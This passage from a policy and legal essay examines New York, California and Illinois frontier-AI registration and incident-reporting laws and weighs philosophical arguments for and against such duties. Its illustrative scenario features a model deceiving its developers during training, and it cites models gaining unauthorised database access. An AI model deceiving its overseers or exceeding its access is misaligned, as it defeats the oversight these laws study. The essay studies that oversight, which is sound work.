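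### Could the office refuse a complete filing?

Section 1428 looks like a licensing law because it bans operating without a statement. A licensing authority could refuse a filing because it believed the company's next model was dangerous, even if the company had completed the form truthfully and paid its share. Whether section 1428 is a licensing law depends on whether it gives officials that power.

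The section creates a registration because nothing in it allows the office to refuse a statement. It has no procedure for approving, rejecting, suspending or revoking a statement, and no standard for deciding whether a developer is fit to operate. The penalties are for failing to file, filing falsely or failing to pay. One clause refers to the time of filing as "the time of registration". The office may adopt rules to implement the act, but a rule that made acceptance depend on a safety review would be hard to describe as implementing a section that contains no such review.

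The office's control over the form still matters, because it could add a question about planned training runs. A company that left the answer blank would have filed an incomplete statement and could be operating illegally. But if the company answered fully, the office would have to accept the statement, however alarming the answer. It could then ask further questions or warn other agencies, but section 1428 wouldn't let it forbid the run.

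Even a company that ignores the section faces a fine from the office, not an order to switch off its model. But the act preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general may have further options.

A different concern is how far the office could expand these duties through rulemaking. Under section 1429, it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they will "facilitate safety and transparency". Almost any extra report about a frontier model would meet that test. New York could quite possibly require advance notice of training runs this way, without a new vote in the legislature. The office must find a benefit but doesn't have to weigh it against the cost, so the section offers little guidance on where reporting should stop.

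California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that recognise equivalent federal rules, but gives it no general power to require additional reports. That decision stays with the legislature. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

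### The portal opens

New York's office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers therefore had just over seven weeks to register before 1 January.

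Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain what New York would do about companies that don't register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and said hiring was under way.

DIGIT is very new. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). She has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The argument that the 72-hour limit helps prevent harm depends on having people who understand deceptive models well enough to read an incident report about one and decide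 within hours whether to call the police.

### The illustrative run under the state laws

Suppose the company in the earlier example had revenue of $2 billion in 2026, does some of its development in New York, and has never trained a model this large. On 19 May 2027, day 80 of the run, its staff establish that the model has been deceiving them in a way that counts as a critical safety incident.

| Date | Point in the run | California | New York |
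|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Training starts | Safety framework must be public | Disclosure statement must be on file and framework public |
| 27 April | Day 58, run passes 10^26 | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 20 May | Day 81 | Report to an appropriate authority, if the danger to life is imminent | Same |
| 22 May | Day 83 | Nothing due | Ordinary incident report |
| About 1 June | Day 93 | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment | Same |
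| 3 June | Day 95 | Ordinary incident report | Nothing due |
| Release | After 24 June | Transparency report | Same |

New York's office would hear of the incident with 33 days of training left, and California's with 21. Either could contact the company before training ended, but neither could order it to stop. If the largest cluster, Colossus 2, completed the run in four days and staff discovered the deception on the second, the run would end before either state's reporting deadline, even New York's 72-hour limit.

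Without the incident, the states would learn very little. The disclosure statement is due because this is the company's first frontier model. If the company had already registered for an earlier one, it would file nothing on 1 March, and the first routine document to describe the new model might be the transparency report on its release. Sharing the model with outside testers beforehand wouldn't make that report due sooner, because neither law counts access given primarily for evaluation as deployment. If the company never released the model, the quarterly summaries would be the only routine way for officials to learn of it.

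### Illinois and the return of the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, revenue test and maximum fines as New York's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although some duties start a year later. Large frontier developers must file an ownership disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and renew it every year, twice as often as in New York. They must report incidents within 72 hours, with the same 24-hour limit for imminent danger. The reports go to both the agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

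California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns, monthly updates to those who use it and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine also mistakenly credits Illinois with going further than California by requiring these three things. The new requirement in Illinois is the audit.

Illinois's law requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. It also sets requirements for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest and for publishing the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable duty. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026),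 New York's legislature had passed one but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

An auditor with access to a company's records could discover that a promised test never took place, or perhaps that the company never reported an incident. But auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The audits are also too infrequent to catch many problems as they happen. The company in the example would first need an audit in 2028, six months after its run ended, and later runs of the same length could begin and end between two audits.

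New York may follow with a proposed successor to the RAISE Act. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would require audits by state-licensed auditors, let regulators examine model development more closely and possibly limit the computing power that companies use. A limit on computing power would go well beyond a duty to inform. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three existing laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good reason not to fix technical standards in a statute, but a weaker reason to oppose audits, since auditors can check a developer's current framework however often it changes.

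### Federal bills and the state duties they could replace

Congress has not enacted a comparable law. Levy (2026) reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI while state legislatures had many proposals (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The federal plans pending in December 2026 include a draft Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act, a Senate draft and House plans from November. Unless Congress overrides the state laws, the effect of any federal reporting duty will depend partly on terms the states have already set.

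California and New York each let a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard. The state office must first designate that standard, which can be a law, regulation or guidance document. Its incident-reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The standard doesn't have to require reports to the state, but New York requires the developer to send the state office a copy of each federal report. A developer that chooses this route and then violates the federal standard also violates state law. Illinois has a similar arrangement but also requires that the federal standard mandate audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

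A federal bill with a 15-day reporting deadline might replace California's incident reports but would have trouble qualifying as a substitute in New York, where the deadline is 72 hours. Without an audit requirement, it would not qualify in Illinois, whatever its deadline. The White House's October mandate is unlikely to qualify in any of the three states because it covers only security incidents, which would exclude a model deceiving its developer inside the laboratory.

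The federal government's existing voluntary arrangements don't provide a common definition either. According to Crowell & Moring, the executive order on frontier models sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify. The state laws could therefore cover a company that the federal programme doesn't, or the reverse.

California and New York accept a federal filing in place of a state one only for incident reports. Neither state accepts one in place of its quarterly summaries, and New York has no provision for accepting a federal registration in place of its disclosure statement. If Congress created a national register and left state law unchanged, a large developer would have to file with both the federal government and New York.

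## The case that a harmless omission may be punished to prevent harm

In 1859 the philosopher John Stuart Mill supported a law requiring shopkeepers to record the name of everyone who bought poison. He accepted that many buyers had a perfectly good use for it, and a shopkeeper who sold to one of them without making a record would have hurt nobody. Those who defend compulsory registration and reporting for AI developers as a way to prevent harm make much the same argument. Philosophers of criminal law have since worked out that the argument depends on more assumptions than Mill stated.

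### Mill's poison register

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Poison was a hard case for him because people wanted it for innocent and useful purposes as well as for murder. He wrote that the state would be right to ban poison if people used it only for murder, but that any restriction aimed at murderers would also fall on everyone else.

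Mill therefore looked for a rule that would hinder the murderer more than the honest buyer. He accepted a warning label, since no buyer could object to knowing that the contents are poisonous. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred a register in which the seller would record the exact time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the quality and quantity sold. The seller would also ask what the poison was for and record the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present.

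The idea came from Jeremy Bentham, an earlier philosopher and legal reformer, who called such records "preappointed evidence", evidence that people create in advance in case they need it later. In contract law, for example, a witness's signature makes a forged contract harder to pass off as real, though it doesn't make the bargain any fairer. Mill knew the theory well because he had edited Bentham's *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*. *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXXI* (1989) includes his edition.

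Under Mill's register, anyone who answers the questions can buy the poison, whereas a buyer who needed a doctor's certificate could be refused one. The certificate therefore resembles a licence, while the register resembles the duties to inform that now apply to AI developers. Mill expected the register to be "no material impediment" to buying poison, but a serious obstacle to misusing it undetected.

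The seller of poison has to record harmless sales as well as suspicious ones. If he could skip the entry whenever a customer seemed respectable, a murderer could stay off the register by appearing respectable. The penalty for an omitted entry protects the register as a whole, even if the buyer only wanted to kill rats.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a shopkeeper records what a stranger bought and usually has no reason to falsify it, while an AI developer reports on itself and may have a lot to hide. On the other hand, Mill thought that restrictions on poison mainly infringed the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. He regarded trade as a social act that society may in principle control, for example to protect workers in dangerous jobs. By that standard, a company that sells access to a model has weaker grounds to object to reporting requirements than a private person who has to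 say why they are buying arsenic.

### Two harm principles

Buying poison to kill rats harms nobody, so it is not obvious how Mill's principle could let the state interfere with it. According to *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Brown argued in 1972 that the principle permits interference only with conduct that is itself harmful. Lyons argued in 1979 that it also permits interference with harmless conduct, such as refusing to help someone, if the interference prevents harm. Although Tunick defended Brown's reading in 2024, suggesting that only this reading explains why Mill resisted legal interference with prostitutes, the poison register fits Lyons's reading better.

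Edwards (2014), in *Harm Principles*, shows that people who argue about "the harm principle" often have different principles in mind. Under an act-centred principle, the state may make an act a crime only if the act is itself harmful. Under an instrumental principle, the state may make an act a crime only if doing so will probably prevent harm. Whatever Mill meant, these principles permit different laws. Satisfying either principle isn't enough to justify a law, because a law that prevents harm can still be too vague to follow or violate a basic right.

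Edwards illustrates the difference with a trespasser who enters a stranger's house, naps in the bed and leaves without anyone finding out. A strict act-centred principle gives the state no right to punish him. To apply the instrumental principle, a legislator compares two worlds that differ only in whether the law bans harmless trespass. Without the ban, more people would enter houses they believed to be empty. Some would be mistaken and cause harm, and some owners would spend more on security or feel less able to enjoy their homes. If the ban would probably prevent such harm, it meets the instrumental principle's condition, even though this trespasser caused none.

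The same comparison applies when a developer leaves a safe model off a register. An act-centred principle can't support a fine, even in versions that also cover acts creating an unjustified risk, because the omission causes no harm and creates no such risk. Under the instrumental principle, the comparison is between a world with the filing duty and an otherwise identical world without it. Both worlds already have laws that penalise people who cause harm, so the filing duty gets credit only for preventing harm that those laws would have failed to prevent.

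Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, draw nearly the same distinction and use drink-driving to show why the act-centred principle is too narrow. Some drivers know, perhaps from tests, that they can drive safely with slightly more alcohol in their blood than the law allows. Lawyers sometimes call this "abstract endangerment", but Duff and Marshall object that the label hides the fact that such a driver endangers nobody. Defenders of reporting duties should likewise admit that most late forms do not endanger the public. The instrumental principle doesn't require them to claim otherwise.

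John Gardner and Stephen Shute reached a similar view in an essay on rape published in 2000. They argue, in a passage that Duff and Marshall quote, that a criminal law satisfies the harm principle when, "if the action were not criminalized, that would be harmful". Applying this test means considering what people would do if the action were legal. If reporting were optional, developers with nothing to hide might still report, but those with the worst problems would have the strongest reason to stay silent. The argument is weaker if every developer would report voluntarily, because a compulsory rule would then add little.

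An obvious objection to the instrumental principle is that it allows the state to use one person to control another. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, whom Edwards quotes, argue that punishing someone to prevent harm that might otherwise occur treats her merely as a means. Edwards replies that using people as a means is often harmless, as when a traveller buys a ticket from a clerk. It would be wrong for the traveller to ignore the clerk's own claims, for example by hitting him and taking the ticket. Likewise, a legislature respects the people it punishes if it punishes only those who have acted wrongly and deserve it. This reply justifies punishing developers who fail to file a required report only if that failure is wrong.

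### Why breaking a harmless rule can be wrong

Duff and Marshall begin their explanation with a government that wants to reduce harm on the roads. It could urge drivers to take care, but some would ignore it, and even conscientious drivers wouldn't know how much they could safely drink. Guidelines would tell them, but drivers tend to overrate their skill and would make exceptions for themselves. The government therefore makes binding rules about speed, alcohol and driving tests. These rules inevitably restrict some people who would have driven safely without them.

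To enforce those rules, it needs others. Drivers must carry a licence or produce one on request, and keep documents showing that their cars have passed inspection. Duff and Marshall concede that such rules don't directly prevent harm and that breaking them creates no direct risk. They defend these rules because they make the main rules easier to enforce, provided that the burden is reasonable. They add that officials' convenience should not readily outweigh citizens' freedom from burdens. Most duties to register or report support other rules in this way, so their value depends on the rest of the system.

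Duff and Marshall argue that an excellent driver has a civic duty to obey the alcohol limit, even though it doesn't make her safer, if a general limit is needed to make other drivers safe and the burden on her is light. Breaking the limit would then wrong her fellow citizens even though it endangers none of them. A careful AI developer is in the same position. Officials may learn nothing useful from its report, but they can't know in advance which developers are careful, and a rule that exempted careful developers would let every developer exempt itself.

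In this account, the regulation makes the conduct wrong, and that wrong gives the state a reason to punish it. The argument would be circular if the criminal penalty made the conduct wrong. Because the offence is breaking the rule, proof of safety is no defence. But Duff and Marshall think that criminal liability should generally require some fault, such as knowledge or negligence about the facts that put someone in breach. A developer that reasonably estimated its run at 9 × 10^25 operations and later found it had used 1.1 × 10^26 would then have an answer to a criminal charge.

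The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* similarly permits a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The act has no matching exception for a developer that fails to send a report.

Duff and Marshall claim only that there is good reason to criminalise such breaches, and they accept that other responses may be better. New York's fines are civil penalties, so the state doesn't have to show that a late filer deserves criminal condemnation. That makes them easier to justify than the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, under which a company's staff could have faced prison. However, Duff and Marshall note that the European Court of Human Rights decides for itself whether a charge is criminal for the purposes of a fair trial, whatever the state calls it.

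Picinali (2016), in *The Denial of Procedural Safeguards in Trials for Regulatory Offences*, adds that regulatory duties are conditions on an activity that a person has chosen, in the form "you may do this, provided that you do that". The duty to hold a driving licence, for example, applies only to people who drive, unlike the duty not to kill, which applies to everyone. New York's disclosure statement takes the same form, since a large frontier developer may develop a model provided that it files. A company can avoid the duty by training smaller models, which makes the duty easier to justify than one imposed on everybody. That option is of little use to a company whose whole business is training large models.

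Thorburn (2011), in *Constitutionalism and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, raises a deeper objection to Duff's general theory, which treats a criminal trial as a community calling one of its members to account. Clubs and churches also call their members to account but have no right to imprison them, so something more must explain why the state may use force. The 2015 argument is less exposed to this objection because it justifies the regulation by the harm it prevents, before the question of guilt arises. But this makes the argument depend heavily on whether the regulation prevents harm.

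### Why the duty falls on the developer

Even if someone should warn the authorities, it doesn't follow that the developer should. Ashworth's *Positive Duties, Regulation and the Criminal Sanction* examines a growing number of English laws that require people to report. For example, professionals must report suspected money laundering, and everyone must report information about acts of terrorism. Most of the strictest laws carry up to five years in prison for failing to report.

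Ashworth names four considerations that support such a duty: the seriousness of the harm, the secrecy of the situation, the person's professional responsibility, and the person's closeness to the danger. Secrecy and closeness are the strongest grounds for imposing the duty on AI developers, because a company's staff may be the only people who know what an unreleased model can do. The harm that the state laws are meant to prevent is also serious enough to support the duty. Professional responsibility is harder to apply, since AI engineers don't belong to a regulated profession as doctors do.

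Ashworth's examples mostly concern reports about other people's crimes. A developer reporting on its own training run has more control over the danger than a teacher who suspects a parent of child abuse, so it has a stronger duty to report. But it also has more to lose by reporting, which makes its report less reliable.

### Four ways a report can prevent harm

A report can help most directly if an official reads it and acts. The event must become reportable before the harm is complete, and the developer must notice it and describe it truthfully. Someone who understands the report must then read it in time and be able to do something useful. New York's office has to review developers' incident reports and consider passing them to the attorney general. It has no power to stop a model, so it would have to persuade the company or find another agency that could act. Bommasani and colleagues suggest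 that existing authorities could use their current powers to deal with some of the risks that incident reports uncover. A police unit that investigates hacking, for instance, doesn't need an AI law to respond to an attack in progress.

A duty to disclose can change a developer's behaviour before anything is disclosed. A company that will soon have to describe its security, for example, may improve it first. This works only if the company fears how readers will react and there is a real chance that a false description would be discovered. Customers and investors can react to a published document, but only officials can react to a confidential one. In New York, a developer that redacts part of a published document must generally describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years, which makes it riskier to redact a page merely because it is embarrassing.

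A duty to report findings can also give developers a reason not to look for them. Legislators can reduce this danger by requiring developers to conduct assessments as well as report the results.

Filing can also force a developer to assess itself, even if no official reads the filing. Employees who have to explain how their company would respond to a theft of its weights must first find out whether it has a plan. This works only if the question takes real effort to answer and the answer reaches a manager who can fix the problem. New York's disclosure statement prompts almost no self-assessment because it asks for information a company already has, such as its address. The safety framework should prompt more, because a large developer must describe, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights and handles incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes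 a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The annual review achieves little if the company reapproves last year's text without reassessing it.

Finally, records can guide later rules and help to assign blame, as Mill's register was meant to do. Even if a report arrives too late to stop an incident, investigators can use it to learn who knew what and when, and legislators can use it to learn which safeguards failed. Speed matters little for these purposes, but the reports must be accurate and comparable, and somebody must study them in time to prevent further harm. New York's act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for an injury, and dated reports could help either side in that dispute.

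### What a duty is worth

For the case in which an official intervenes, a simple formula gives the yearly value of a duty:

value = (chance of a true report) × (chance that someone reads it in time) × (chance that action averts the harm) × (expected harm) − cost.

Each chance assumes that the previous step has succeeded. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1 per cent chance each year of an event that causes $1 billion of damage gives an expected harm of $10 million a year.

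Suppose that developers report truthfully 80 per cent of the time, that a competent official reads half of those reports in time, and that the official's action then averts the harm in one case in ten. Before costs, the duty is worth

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $10 million = $400,000 a year.

Suppose also that complying takes 5,000 hours a year, the Commerce Department's estimate for its 2024 proposal. Whether the duty is worth having then depends on the hourly rate of the people who fill in the forms. It is worth having at $60 an hour, when the annual cost is $300,000, but not at $100 an hour, when the cost rises to $500,000.

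Other assumptions matter far more:

| Assumption changed | True report | Read in time | Averts harm | Expected harm a year | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $10 million | $400,000 |
| Most developers conceal problems | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| The office has too few staff | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | $10 million | $40,000 |
| Officials can order a halt | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $10 million | $1.6 million |
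| The event has a 10 per cent yearly chance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $100 million | $4 million |
| The event has a 0.01 per cent yearly chance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $4,000 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of a thousand, and the evidence doesn't rule out either. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely severe AI harms are. Two people could therefore agree on how a reporting office works and still disagree about whether to have one.

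Because the formula multiplies its terms, a duty is worthless if any one of them is zero. Perfect honesty would raise the first chance from 0.8 to 1, adding only a quarter to the duty's value. The chance that action averts the harm starts at 0.1, so there is much more room to raise it. On these numbers, a legislature that wants a more valuable reporting duty should focus more on what officials can do with a true report than on catching false ones.

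That conclusion weakens if the developers who lie are also the dangerous ones. Suppose the 20 per cent of reports that are false come from companies responsible for half of the expected harm. The duty can then help prevent only the other half, so the first chance should be 0.5, and the value falls from $400,000 to $250,000.

The formula also leaves out benefits that don't depend on an official's response. If filing led developers to fix enough problems to cut the expected harm by 1 per cent, that would be worth $100,000 a year. The cost estimate of 5,000 hours leaves out officials' salaries and the damage if someone stole the reports. At the original chances, an office that cost $5 million a year would pay for itself through intervention alone only if the expected harm were at least $125 million.

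### Applying the argument to AI

New York's legislators justified disclosure in finding 8 of the RAISE Act on the same ground as California's findings, that voluntary publication leaves gaps. They concluded that disclosures should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". This reasoning is close to Gardner and Shute's argument because it rests on what some developers would leave out if the law allowed them to. Standardized reports are also easier to compare, which helps customers react and legislators learn.

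In Finding 9, the New York State Legislature calls timely incident reports essential for authorities to learn promptly of ongoing and emerging risks, and says the reports enable the government to "monitor effectively" if models develop threatening abilities. California's findings also mention assessing and responding. Finding 9 omits both, which fits the office's limited powers, but monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts on the information.

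Bommasani and colleagues advised California to "trust but verify", without endorsing any particular bill. The government would trust developers to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, but would have independent ways to check their claims. Whistleblower protection and outside evaluation would supplement the developers' own disclosures. In the formula, verification raises the chance that a report is true. SB 53 has no audit requirement, so it enacted the advice on trust more fully than the advice on verification. Illinois's law comes closer to the original advice.

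A different argument starts from how little is known about AI risk. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because the law produces evidence that can inform later policy. It also argues that some risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases.

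An invented example shows how much such evidence could be worth. Suppose strict safety rules would cost $200 million a year, and would prevent $1 billion of harm a year if a certain danger is real but nothing if it isn't. Legislators think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is real. Acting now would bring an expected loss of $200 million − 0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million a year, so they do nothing. If reports could settle the question, legislators would impose the rules only if the danger were real, and the expected gain would be 0.1 × ($1 billion − $200 million) = $80 million a year. Reports with only a one-in-ten chance of settling it would still be worth $8 million, twenty times the value of intervention in the original example.

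This may be the best argument for reporting duties in AI, because it holds even if officials can't stop an incident within hours. But it depends on legislators being willing to change their minds. If they would reject strict rules, or impose them, whatever the reports contained, the reports would not affect that decision. The reports must also contain the relevant facts, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

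Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models in 2023, before any of the state laws existed. A registry provides little evidence about risk by itself, but officials can't notice that a report is missing unless they know who should have sent one. Registration is therefore a small burden that helps officials enforce the other duties, much as driving licences help them enforce the rules of the road.

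The three proposals are less independent than they appear. Cuéllar co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, Singer was a lead writer of both, and Hadfield reviewed a draft of the California report. Their agreement therefore counts for less than agreement among strangers would. The people behind the proposals are also not all outside the industry, since Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, one of the companies that must report.

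## The case that such duties need strict limits

Most writers who want strict limits on registration and reporting duties accept that prevention can justify some of them, but worry that the same reasoning could justify adding further duties indefinitely. A register, for example, helps officials notice when a developer has failed to report. By the same reasoning, a legislature could make developers keep records of how they completed the register, let officials inspect those records, and penalise anyone who helps a developer stay off the register. Each measure would make the previous one slightly more effective.

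### How one duty leads to another

The growth argument is an objection to only one premise, that the state may impose a duty whenever doing so helps prevent harm. Suppose a legislature accepts this premise and applies it to the illustrative 116-day run.

In a hypothetical example, a legislature first requires a developer to report critical safety incidents. Staff can't report what they have no record of, so the legislature also requires the developer to log what the model does during training. Some developers might keep poor logs, so each must certify every quarter that its logs are complete. A lot can go wrong in a quarter, so the legislature requires weekly certificates instead, or 16 over the run. A developer might lie in them, so the company that rents out the chips must report any customer whose certificates look doubtful. Finally, a consultant might advise developers on how to avoid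 filing, so the legislature makes it an offence to give such advice or to fail to report a consultant who does.

Breaking the last rule is only very remotely connected to injuring anyone. Yet the legislature needed no new principle at any step, because each rule made the previous one slightly more likely to work.

English criminal law already adds further responsibility to some existing crimes. Ashworth, in *A New Generation of Omissions Offences?*, distinguishes this from making new kinds of conduct criminal. Under the Immigration Act 2016, for example, a court can make an enforcement order against a company that has committed certain offences. If the company disobeys the order without a reasonable excuse, it commits a further offence, and so does a company officer whose neglect contributed to the disobedience. Ashworth also points out that Parliament has added such responsibility selectively.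 English law has an offence of failing to report suspected money laundering, but no general offence of failing to report a crime.

The legal scholar Petter Asp warns of "preventionism", in which legislators stop asking why an act should be a crime and ask only how to achieve some result, as Walen (2013) summarises it in *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*. In the training example, the legislature asked at every step whether the new rule would help, and always concluded that it would.

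Suppose each duty costs $30,000 a year, the first averts $400,000 of harm a year, and each further duty averts a tenth as much as the one before. The second duty would avert $40,000 of harm a year, which is more than it costs, but the third would avert only $4,000. If each duty had to avert more harm than it costs, regulators would stop after the second.

| Duty | Harm averted a year | Cost a year | Net value |
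|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | $400,000 | $30,000 | $370,000 |
| Keep logs | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Certify the logs quarterly | $4,000 | $30,000 | −$26,000 |
| Certify them weekly | $400 | $30,000 | −$29,600 |
| Make chip owners report customers | $40 | $30,000 | −$29,960 |

All five duties avert some harm, so the premise justifies all five. A legislature that weighed them as a package would approve them too, since together they avert $444,440 of harm a year and cost $150,000. But the last three together cost $85,560 a year more than the harm they avert. To know where to stop, the legislature has to ask what each duty adds to those it already has.

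A defender of reporting can fairly reply that the premise is oversimplified. Helping to prevent harm is necessary to justify a duty, but few philosophers think it is sufficient. The growth argument therefore doesn't count against the first duty, or even the second. It does show that defenders of any of these duties need to say what conditions a duty must meet besides helping to prevent harm.

### Husak's seven constraints

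The philosopher Douglas Husak has made the best-known attempt to say what other conditions the criminal law must meet. His *Six Questions About Overcriminalization* (2023) describes a class of "ancillary" offences, which forbid one thing in order to reduce something associated with it. His examples include money laundering and going equipped for a burglary. A crime of failing to file a safety report would belong to the same class.

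Husak's book *Overcriminalization* (2008) proposes seven constraints on what a legislature may make a crime. He thinks four are already implicit in criminal law. A criminal statute must aim at a nontrivial harm or evil, the conduct must in some sense be wrongful, offenders must deserve their punishment, and the law's supporters must justify it. He draws the other three from a test that American courts apply to some legislation. The state must have a substantial interest in the law's purpose, and the law must directly advance that purpose and go no further than necessary.

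Gardner, in a review also titled *Overcriminalization*, admires the book but argues that the first four constraints would do little to restrain a legislature. He says every legislator believes that a new crime targets a real harm. Breaking a law is wrong if the law itself is morally acceptable, so the wrongfulness requirement can't help decide whether the law is acceptable. He thinks the desert requirement has the same defect. On the burden of justification, he says legislators owe the public reasons for everything they do, not only for creating crimes.

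Victor Tadros, another philosopher of criminal law, makes the related criticism that nobody can apply a constraint against punishing conduct that isn't wrong without a separate theory of what is wrong. In *Crime and the Distribution of Security*, he adds that any plausible set of constraints will allow many different laws, so legislators also need principles for choosing among those laws. He also criticizes the maxim that criminal law should be a last resort, because no one could disagree with it if it means that the state should use criminal law only when nothing else would be better.

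The weekly certificate illustrates the criticism. It is meant to prevent a grave harm, and a developer that skipped it would be breaking a rule the legislature believes is justified. Only the last two constraints give an opponent much basis for objecting, because weekly certificates may not advance safety at all and quarterly ones may do nearly as well. Peter Ramsay goes further in *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship*, arguing that British terrorism and money-laundering offences are compatible with Husak's constraints when understood as protecting potential victims. If so, the constraints Husak meant to limit the growth of criminal law may make that growth look legitimate.

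Gardner's own proposal is more demanding. It requires a law to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent, and to do so in proportion to that harm. Most of Husak's critics could accept that, though legislators would then have the hard job of finding out whether their laws work.

### Laying a remote harm at someone's door

In the 1990s, Andreas von Hirsch asked when it is fair to hold one person answerable for harm that someone else goes on to cause. His later book with Andrew Simester, *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), limits criminal liability for such harm to cases where holding the first person answerable is fair.

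In their book, Simester and von Hirsch first have the legislator weigh the gravity and likelihood of the eventual harm against the value of the conduct and the intrusion on people's choices, according to Ferzan's review, *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013). The law must also respect rights such as privacy and free expression. Simester and von Hirsch don't think this is enough when the harm is remote, because liberty becomes one consideration among several and nothing determines how much it should count.

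On this view, the person must therefore also be "normatively involved" in the later wrongdoing. People are involved if they advocate a crime, assist it, advise on how to commit it, or supply something whose core function is to do harm, such as a military flamethrower. Selling a car doesn't count, because cars have legitimate uses. Merely setting an example that others might follow doesn't count either.

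Like a car, a general-purpose AI model has mostly legitimate uses. If terrorists misuse one, the developer is not responsible for the attack just because it registered late, since the delay neither encouraged nor helped them. A developer that fails to report a theft of model weights is harder to excuse. It knows that thieves have the weights, it may be the only one who can warn anybody, and its silence gives the thieves time. The developer's responsibility for harm therefore justifies a duty to report incidents much better than a duty to register.

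Ferzan thinks the list of ways to be involved is too short. She would ask whether someone's conduct imposes an unjustifiable risk on others, even if the harm depends on another person's choice. She borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Moore, who argues that people may not stack flax beside a railway when they know its engines throw sparks. A developer that keeps valuable weights on a badly secured server is in a similar position. Ferzan admits that somebody still has to decide which risks are unjustifiable. But however that is decided, a safe developer's late registration would create very little risk.

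Simester and von Hirsch also require that the eventual harm be something the state could properly punish if the conduct caused it directly. They reject the argument that the state should ban drugs because drugs weaken the work ethic, since laziness isn't a crime. Mass killing clearly meets this condition, but a shortfall in American industry's capacity to build advanced models does not, because it isn't a wrong that anyone commits. The Commerce Department's wish in 2024 to know whether industry could build enough of these models might justify a voluntary survey, but it can't justify the year in prison that a developer could face under the Defense Production Act for withholding a report.

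### Lighter means and proportionate burdens

Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner led an Oxford research project on coercive powers that the state uses for prevention. According to *Preventive Justice*, UKRI's public record of the project, they based their principles for restraining these powers on the rights that each power takes away. The principles include procedural rights at a public hearing, standards for assessing risk, and a requirement to choose "the least restrictive appropriate alternative".

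This last principle helps keep these duties from expanding. If quarterly certificates would expose almost every developer with poor logs, the state shouldn't demand weekly ones. But "appropriate" is somewhat open to interpretation. Weekly certificates would expose a few more developers, and a legislature determined to find them could say that quarterly ones were not an appropriate alternative.

Ashworth thinks the seriousness and secrecy of a wrong count in favour of a duty to report it, and he would not impose one where the wrong is neither serious nor especially hard to bring to light. He thinks individuals should have such a duty only if they can perform it easily and safely. He would ask more of companies, which may have to spend a lot on supervision, because they run the activity for profit, but he would still consider a regulatory penalty before a criminal one. He also says that the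 maximum sentence should reflect the seriousness of the failure to prevent the crime, not the seriousness of the crime itself.

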